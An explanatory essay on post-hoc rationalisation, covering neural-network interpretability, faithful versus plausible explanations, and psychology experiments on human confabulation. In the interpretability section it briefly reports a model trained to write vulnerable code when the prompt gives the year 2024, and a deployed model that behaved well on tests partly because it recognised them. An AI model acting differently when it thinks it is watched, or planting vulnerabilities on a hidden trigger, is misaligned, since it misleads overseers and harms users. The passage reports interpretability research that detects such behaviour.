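# Post-hoc rationalisation and the limits of human explanations of model behaviour

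## What it means to explain a model's behaviour

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving plausible reasons for a decision after the fact, when those reasons did not produce it. Psychologists have long studied this in people, who often do it in good faith. Explanations of artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image recognition and many automated decisions about credit and insurance, now raise a similar worry. A network produces its output through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, which people then describe in a sentence or two. Researchers disagree about how often such descriptions are true of the network, and about whether explanations need to be readable by people.

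### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a very large formula. It takes numbers that encode an input (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question, the boxes on a loan form) and passes them through a series of layers made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products and another fixed number, b, and usually applies one more rule, such as turning any negative total into zero. With that rule, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The result goes to the next layer, and the last layer's outputs are the network's answer.

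Developers do not choose a network's weights. They start with random ones, run the network on examples, and use an algorithm to repeatedly shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the consequence: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

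This is why the weights contain no reasons. Training adjusts them to reduce error, but it doesn't record why the network rejects an applicant. The weight between two neurons might be −0.7, but its effect depends on all the inputs to the first neuron and on everything the second neuron feeds into. Even a model with a single layer can be hard to interpret from its weights. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a model that estimates flu risk from a list of facts about a patient. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the list also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

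The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The activations change: these are the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, and most attempts to explain a network from the inside start from them. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) has a long list of activations, and every layer adds something to that list. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

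final list = starting list for the word + the sum of what each layer added.

Components called attention heads carry information from one word's list of numbers to another's, while other components transform each list on its own. The model adds these contributions together, so researchers can examine each component's contribution separately.

Some neurons stand for one thing, but others respond to things with no obvious connection. The most famous example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts must share neurons. They began to study features instead, where a feature is a pattern of activations taken to stand for one concept. In the simplest version, a feature is a fixed list of numbers φ, and researchers measure how strongly it is present by multiplying φ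 entry by entry with the activations h and adding up the products. To find many features at once, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers disagree about whether the switch to features is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for sharing and that people can make sense of most neurons directly.

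A circuit is a part of the network, made up of components or features and the connections between them, that researchers think performs one identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin. According to the paper, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A clear label on a feature does not show that the network uses it, so the researchers tested the explanation with an intervention, which means changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. If it had still answered Austin, that would have been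 evidence against the explanation, even though the explanation sounded sensible.

### Three things called explanation

The word "explanation" covers at least three products, and confusion follows when people judge one by the standards of another.

An explanation addressed to a user, such as a rejected loan applicant, is meant to let that person act, for example by correcting a wrong entry or objecting to the decision. Lipton, writing as the European Union was introducing a right to explanation, argued that a useful explanation of this kind must make claims that could turn out false, and must offer a way to contest those claims and have the decision changed if they are wrong.

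A researcher wants an account of the mechanism, such as the Dallas circuit. Mechanistic interpretability aims to produce such accounts by explaining a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. In an early paper quoted by the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), Elhage and colleagues compared this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Researchers want to predict what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and to repair it. Lipton illustrates why this matters with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that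 treatment away from them. Researchers could detect this problem from an account of what the model relies on, but not from its accuracy on the old records.

A formal description of a model can be written for another program to read. One simple kind is a list of if-then rules that imitates the network. A computer can run the rules on thousands of cases and count how often they give the network's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses this score under the name "fidelity". Some researchers would go much further and leave the whole analysis to programs. Because a formal description is for checking and prediction, it could be a million lines long and still be useful, whereas a letter to an applicant has to be short enough for a person to read.

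### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations, and most of the later argument depends on this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

A hypothetical loan model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant who earns £24,000 and lives in postcode district A scores 38, so the bank rejects the application, giving low income as the reason in its letter. The bank's auditor then reruns the application with the income, the postcode district, or both changed.

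| Made-up scores | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Income £24,000 | 38 (rejected) | 63 (approved) |
| Income £60,000 | 41 (rejected) | 90 (approved) |

Raising the income to £60,000 does not change the decision, but changing the postcode while keeping the income at £24,000 reverses it. The low income cited in the letter is a plausible reason, since lenders do care about income, but it is an unfaithful account of this rejection and therefore a rationalisation.

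Nobody has to have lied to produce the letter. It may come from a separate program that developers trained on people's explanations, so it writes what a person would have written. Lipton describes a real system like this, in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on explanations from human players, describes the strategy in words. Nothing in that training makes the descriptions reflect what the first model computed.

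The table also shows why faithfulness comes in degrees. Income does affect the score, adding 3 points in district A and 27 in district B. A better letter would say that in district A even £60,000 would not have been enough. Changing one entry at a time gives a clear answer only if the entries contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind many explanations of this type, but do not endorse it. They doubt that anyone will ever produce a strictly faithful explanation, because every summary of a network loses something, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, for which models and which inputs. The four scores also don't show how the network uses the postcode. Two networks could produce identical scores by different computations, and telling them apart requires looking at the activations.

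Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to how a model works, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would still learn nothing true about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge is shown a prediction that someone will reoffend.

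In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the same two researchers treat plausibility as an aim of the explainer more than a property of the explanation. People explain to teach, check one another's understanding, assign blame, justify and persuade. For example, a lender facing an angry customer may mostly want to persuade them.

Still, plausibility and faithfulness are related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared explanations written by language models and found that those rated more plausible also tended to score higher on a test of faithfulness that intervenes on activations. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness and far from a substitute for testing it.

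### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Lipton, who found that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model after it has given its answer.

A model is transparent as a whole if a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning, and its training algorithm is transparent if one can prove, for instance, that it always arrives at a single solution. Deep networks do badly on the first and last tests. A decision tree with thousands of branches also does badly on the first, and Lipton denies that any type of model is inherently transparent. Post-hoc explanations include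 descriptions in words, pictures of what the network responds to, and similar past cases. Developers can add them to a finished model without reducing its accuracy, which is a large part of their appeal.

Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. Brains are opaque, and the process by which people make decisions may be separate from the one by which they explain them. If we accept after-the-fact reasons from doctors and judges, it seems harsh to demand more of software. But Lipton also notes that people have attributed hiring and admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership when those explanations hid racial or sexual discrimination. Developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience may unintentionally build the same practice into machines.

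*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps that later formed around this distinction. One trusts only models designed to be explained, while the other expects to explain ordinary models afterwards. Companies mostly take the second approach, including for loans and insurance, because they rarely have the expertise to build special models. Madsen and colleagues think neither camp has ensured that its explanations are faithful. Mechanistic interpretability does not fit neatly into either camp, because it usually begins after training but addresses Lipton's transparency question. The risk that an explanation is a rationalisation depends less on when it is produced than on how separate it is from the process it describes.

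### Mechanistic interpretability in late 2026

Barez and colleagues report that researchers can extract millions of features from a large model, find circuits for narrow tasks, and alter behaviour by intervening on what they find. Researchers can also detect some things that a model's outputs do not reveal. In one experiment, they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple classifiers applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a working product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests.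 When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

The field cannot give a complete account of a large model. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single word, not a long answer, and building the tools for a model of 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours of processor time. Researchers who identify a mechanism may still be unable to control it. If they search part of a model and find no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the parts they did not search. Even careful explanations can prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues give an example from research on how networks learn a type of abstract algebra. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both had left things out.

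Two leading teams have accordingly adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks to safety work likely to produce benefits immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These decisions about where to direct effort do not prove that full understanding is impossible. Cammarata, looking at much the same evidence, thinks the outlook has improved.

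### Three views and four questions

There are three views on whether people can, or need to, understand a network's computation. The first is that explanations in ordinary words mislead, because people select the few causes that make a good story and the computation may not have that structure. The second is that people can understand a network well enough if they test their explanations by intervening on the network and discard the ones that fail. The third is that no person needs to follow the analysis, because programs could derive and check the properties that matter.

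They part on four questions:

- Would the same explanation have appeared for a network that had learned nothing, given that, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report, several standard methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights?
- When a language model gives an account of how it reached an answer, does the account match the computation?
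- If developers train a second model to put activations into words, how could anyone tell that the words are right?
- When machines do the checking, what do people still have to understand for themselves?

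## How people invent reasons for what they and others do

Decades of psychology experiments support Lipton's observation that people explain their decisions after the fact, possibly by a separate process. In many of these experiments, the experimenter arranges a cause of someone's behaviour, such as a hint or the position of an object on a table, then asks the person for their reasons and compares the answer with the cause. Psychologists call a false account given in good faith a confabulation. People who confabulate often sound as confident as people who are right.

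### Reasons for everyday choices

The classic paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), combines a review of earlier research with a series of small new studies. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

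In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some of the pairs hinted at an answer. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such hints, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when asked to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

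Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Before giving this hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

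People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in these studies were judging which causes would plausibly produce such a response, not remembering what had happened in their heads. They based these judgements on general theories that they had mostly picked up from their culture. If so, someone who was never in the experiment should be able to give the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and judge the applicant in four ways. The researchers varied five facts about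 the applicant, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants then estimated how each fact had affected their judgements, while observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would affect their own.

The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

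| Judgement | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, a trait for which the culture has clear ideas about what should count, but observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed treating a correct report as evidence that people can observe their own thinking only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation.

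Critics soon challenged the evidence. One early reply argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of the Nisbett and Bellows data showed clear signs that participants had access to their mental processes. The correlations in the table are fragile because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. Averaging also hides whether individual participants knew what had influenced them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the literature review selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. It also objected to the comparison with observers. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, so a participant who agrees with an observer wasn't necessarily guessing.

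Ben Newell and David Shanks challenged the stockings study in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), arguing that position may have influenced shoppers' choices indirectly. If shoppers compare items one after another and tend to favour the latest, the last pair may really have seemed better to them. "It seemed better quality" would then be a true report of one step in the process, though it leaves out why the pair seemed better.

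Nisbett and Wilson accepted that participants might have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish, and that other causes might have mattered more than the ones they had manipulated. They also admitted to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people are wrong in daily life, but they do show that people can give fluent, sensible reasons while missing a cause that the experimenter knows was at work.

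### Explaining an action that began elsewhere in the brain

The objection that participants may have known the real cause is much weaker for studies of split-brain patients. Surgeons treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Each half then receives information that the other does not. A picture flashed on the left side of the visual field reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but in most patients cannot speak.

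Michael Gazzaniga, who has studied these patients since the 1960s, describes the most famous test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's foot and his right hemisphere a snowstorm, then asked him to choose matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he had to answer using his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts that he began "Oh, that's simple" and explained that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

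He built an explanation from what his left hemisphere could see instead of saying that he did not know. The same thing happened with actions that involved no pictures. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient whose right hemisphere could read. When researchers showed it the words "stand up", he stood, and when they asked why, he said he needed to stretch. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for reasons behind events.

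Another experiment in Scientific American suggests that this habit can make people less accurate. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. People have to guess where it will appear next. Always guessing "top" would be right 80% of the time, but people usually look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. That is the expected score for guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Gazzaniga reports that patients settle on "top" when the right hemisphere is tested alone, but always have a theory about the sequence when they answer from the left hemisphere.

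There are few split-brain patients, though, and they had serious neurological illness before surgery. They also differ from one another. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a patient known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters. Asked what job he would pick, P.S. spelled out "automobile race" this way, but said aloud that he would be a draftsman. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case revealed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not necessarily what normally does. The shovel test shows that a speaking person can sincerely explain an action without any information about its cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

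### Defending a choice one did not make

For almost thirty years, few researchers built on Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. They proposed their own method, choice blindness, to fill the gap. Nisbett and Wilson could usually detect a mistake only by comparing groups, because they could not prove that any individual shopper had chosen a pair of stockings because of its position. Choice blindness lets researchers identify specific false statements by individual people.

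In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

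Participants noticed the swap immediately on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants noticed the swap more often when they had unlimited time, but they were no more likely to notice it when the two faces looked very different.

Some of the reasons people gave referred to features that only the wrong face had. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he picked her for her dark hair, which cannot have been the reason. Independent raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the explanations of swapped and genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that special evidence is needed to show that a report is truthful.

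That claim goes further than the data. False explanations can sound like true ones even if true ones are common. A few participants, for instance, gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first chosen, such as praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the photograph they were now holding. The question may also have encouraged people simply to describe the picture in front of them. And choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, so they may not have formed firm reasons.

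Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that some participants had noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it. Later experiments offer better evidence. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues reported that people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it when they chose again, which is hard to explain as politeness.

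The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg altered people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, and 53% of participants then argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. These successful repetitions come largely from one research group, but they cover very different kinds of choice.

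### Chess players who believed they were searching

People can also confabulate about how they think. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked expert chess players to find the quickest win from a given position. The position allowed a well-known five-move checkmate, which all the players spotted quickly, and a less familiar three-move one. After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for something shorter.

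The players' eye movements didn't match their account of what they were doing. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) identified squares that mattered for only one of the two solutions and measured how long players looked at each kind. While the players said they were searching for alternatives, they kept looking at squares belonging to the solution they already had, and none of them found the shorter, three-move solution. A second group saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, and all of them found the three-move solution.

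The effect is surprisingly large. In an earlier experiment with the same two positions, only 18% of Masters found the short solution when the familiar one was also available. Players three standard deviations weaker did about as well (13%) when the familiar solution was absent. A player that much weaker would normally have almost no chance of beating a Master.

The eye-movement study was small. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), a popular account of the research, reports that five experts saw the position with both solutions. Looking at a square is also not quite the same as thinking about it. The experts were shocked when the researchers told them that the short solution had been there all along, and one insisted that it must have been a different problem. The players were probably telling the truth when they said that they were trying to find a better move,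 but they were mistaken about what they were doing as they tried.

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) ran a larger study with 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it and kept looking at that part of the board until the end. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. A first idea therefore seems to be hardest to abandon when it is good enough to pass a quick check. This is worrying for explanations, because a plausible but false explanation usually passes a quick check too.

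### How people build a satisfying explanation

These experiments are mostly about people explaining their own behaviour. A separate line of research is about which explanations people find satisfying, whatever the subject. Together, they suggest how people construct a narrative explanation, meaning one in ordinary words that links a few selected causes in a sequence. No single experiment has followed the whole process, so the account below is pieced together from separate findings.

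When people explain behaviour, they begin by selecting a few of the many causes that contributed to it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people choose causes that come easily to mind and seem to fit the result, so they overlook the order in which they saw things, the context, and events that did not happen. People also expect big effects to have big causes. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked hot bedrooms and irregular hours.

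People also prefer one cause to two. Tania Lombrozo, in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), asked participants to diagnose aliens with two symptoms. A single disease could explain both symptoms, or two separate diseases could explain one each. Without further information, nearly everyone chose the single disease. That is often sensible, since having two independent diseases is usually less likely than having one, but it depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, while each of the other two affects 1 in 10. Then about 1 alien in 100 has both of the common diseases, which makes the two-disease explanation around ten times more likely. When Lombrozo told participants how common the diseases were, they needed disproportionately strong evidence to abandon the single-disease explanation.

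People don't always prefer simpler explanations. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate real answers to questions that members of the public had posted online. People tended to prefer answers that mentioned more causes. Perhaps we prefer a single cause when the options are clearly set out, as in a diagnosis, and more detail when we want to know how something came about. But even a detailed answer includes only a tiny part of what happened.

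After people choose some causes, they often turn them into a story about someone who wants something. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another. Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset, in *The Human Function Compunction* (2009), found that adults under time pressure were more likely to accept false statements about purpose in nature, such as that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise. When people explain their own choices, they are themselves the agent with purposes, and they naturally look for reasons that would justify the choice. For example, they might say they chose a pair of stockings for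 its fine knit, because its position on the right-hand side of a table would not justify buying it.

Even with a handful of causes and a purpose, an explanation has many gaps, which people fill from general knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a person who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and checked that his worst enemies had not been present. His theory may be right about parties in general, but he may be wrong to assume that it applied to this one.

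People also tend not to notice how large the gaps in their understanding are. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and participants were often surprised by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films. They suggested that we mistake seeing or picturing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. We also rarely have to explain how a lock works, so we seldom discover what we don't understand about it.

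The final step is the feeling that the explanation is right. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people feel certain when there are few candidate causes, when those causes are noticeable and plausible, and when they have been associated with the same result before. All of these conditions can hold even when the explanation is false. Oddly, Nisbett and Wilson supported this account by appealing to the reader's own introspection, though they also suggested how to test it. The choice-blindness results are better evidence, since participants were as certain about choices they had not made as about choices they had.

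Information that explains nothing can still make people feel they understand something. Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain regions that were irrelevant to the logic. People without training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones, but they found the bad ones much more satisfying when these mentioned the brain. Students who had taken a neuroscience course made the same mistake, but experts did not. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reproduced the main effect in 2015. Robert Michael and colleagues examined a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. They repeated the experiment behind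 it ten times, with almost 2,000 participants in all, and found little or no effect. The words seem to persuade people more than the pictures do, perhaps because they appear to describe a deeper cause.

The philosopher J. D. Trout drew on research of this kind in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). Trout argued that the satisfying feeling that something makes sense is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate, because it is often a product of overconfidence and of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that we could have predicted an event once we know that it happened. Another philosopher, Stephen Grimm, replied that the feeling may be fairly reliable where a person's background beliefs are mostly correct. The two views can be partly reconciled, because the feeling is more trustworthy where people's explanations get tested. A mechanic's sense of having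 understood a fault deserves some trust because mechanics regularly find out when they are wrong and learn from it. Where nobody checks, an explanation can go on feeling right as long as it fits the theories people already hold.

### When reasons are accurate or useful

People are still sometimes right about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few convincing alternatives. If a stranger hits you, you will know why you dislike him. They also noted that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can partly describe how they weigh evidence, and suggested that this is because they were taught explicit rules.

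The timing and wording of the question matter too. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended reports made while a person is working on a problem. People who think aloud can say what they are attending to, such as a number they are carrying in a sum. If a researcher later asks why they did something, they have to infer an answer and may rely on theory instead of memory. In the comparison of the two methods, researchers collected reports after several different tasks and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every one. Thinking aloud has limits too, since the players in the chess experiments misdescribed their search even while speaking as they worked.

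Explaining can also help people learn. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Michelene Chi and colleagues had schoolchildren read a text about blood circulation. Those who explained each sentence to themselves learned more than those who read the text twice. Joseph Williams and Lombrozo found in 2010 that people who tried to explain why imaginary robots belonged to one category or another were more likely to discover a subtle rule that covered every case. Rozenblit and Keil's participants also benefited in a way, because writing an explanation revealed their ignorance to them.

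The same search for a general rule can mislead people when no such rule exists. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder gave people patterns with exceptions, and those who tried to explain the examples made more mistakes while learning. Explaining seems to push people towards broad patterns, which helps only to the extent that the patterns are real.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others, which would explain why people are so good at producing reasons and so careless about whether they are true. Speakers need persuasive reasons and listeners need to reject bad ones, so people should be lazy and biased when they defend their own opinions but demanding when they judge someone else's. Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*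 (2016), using a version of the choice-blindness trick. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their arguments. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from another person. Among the participants who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was invalid.

The theory also predicts that groups reason better than individuals. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that only 9% of people working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups. This supports the claim that reasoning works better when others can object. It is weaker evidence about how reasoning evolved, because an ability that evolved for some other purpose could also benefit from criticism. Still, the result suggests a practical remedy for confabulation. People are poor at testing their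 own convincing reasons, and someone with no stake in those reasons may do better.

In the studies of stockings, split-brain patients, swapped choices and chess, people explained themselves, so these studies bear most directly on AI systems that describe their own reasoning. In the studies of imaginary diseases, moving shapes, household devices and irrelevant neuroscience, people explained other things, as researchers do when they study a neural network.

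## The case that stories distort our picture of learned systems

If people invent reasons for their own choices, they may also invent reasons for what a neural network does. Several researchers argue that short, readable accounts of trained networks tend to mislead, partly because of how people explain things and partly because of what networks are like. No single author sets out the whole argument, but put together it runs as follows:

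1. Training selects whatever computation lowers the error, whether or not anyone could describe it.
2. On hard tasks, that computation contains far more detail than a person can follow, so an account short enough to read must leave out most of it.
3. People choose what to keep partly because it makes a coherent story, and more than one story usually fits the evidence.
4. A coherent story feels more complete than it is, so readers trust it too much.

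If all this is right, a readable account of a network will often be wrong or badly incomplete without seeming so, even when everyone involved is honest and careful.

The claim about training is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the resulting computations are hard to describe. Natural selection did not favour organs that doctors could explain, yet "the heart is a pump" is short and true. Training could likewise arrive at describable computations because they work, and Cammarata's claim that people can make sense of most neurons suggests that it sometimes does. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other three steps.

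### How short can an accurate account be?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording made the best-known argument that short accounts of learned systems must fail. They start with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, although a player who follows just three rules is unbeatable. Good play is therefore compressible, meaning that a short description captures it. Nobody has found a similarly short description of good play in the board game Go. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, but a reader who masters any small set of rules still has much left to learn, because so much of the skill lies in the remaining rules.

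This difference depends on whether good moves follow a pattern that fits into a few rules. The best evidence that they don't in Go is that people have searched for such a pattern for so long without finding one. Lillicrap and Kording suppose that a game of Go has 800 moves with about 100 reasonable options each, which gives 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and they remark that knowledge that rules out half of them is nearly useless. But the number of possible games does not explain the difference by itself, because tic-tac-toe also has vastly more games than rules.

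The argument is more direct for image recognition. Much of what people know about the world consists of separate facts. No one could work out from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. People can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know many such facts about each, so a network that matches them has to store a similar amount. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

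Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we understand a network best through the recipe that produced it. This recipe has an architecture (how the units connect), an objective (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) and a learning rule (how the weights change in response to errors). A programmer can write it in fewer than 100 lines of code. Someone who knows the recipe can adapt it to a new problem, but the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the network's original task.

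This is real understanding, but it does not answer the questions people usually ask about a particular network. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk could have come from an ordinary recipe, because the problem was in the hospital records. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this gap, noting that a person who heard the contents and label of every training image read out still would not grasp the whole.

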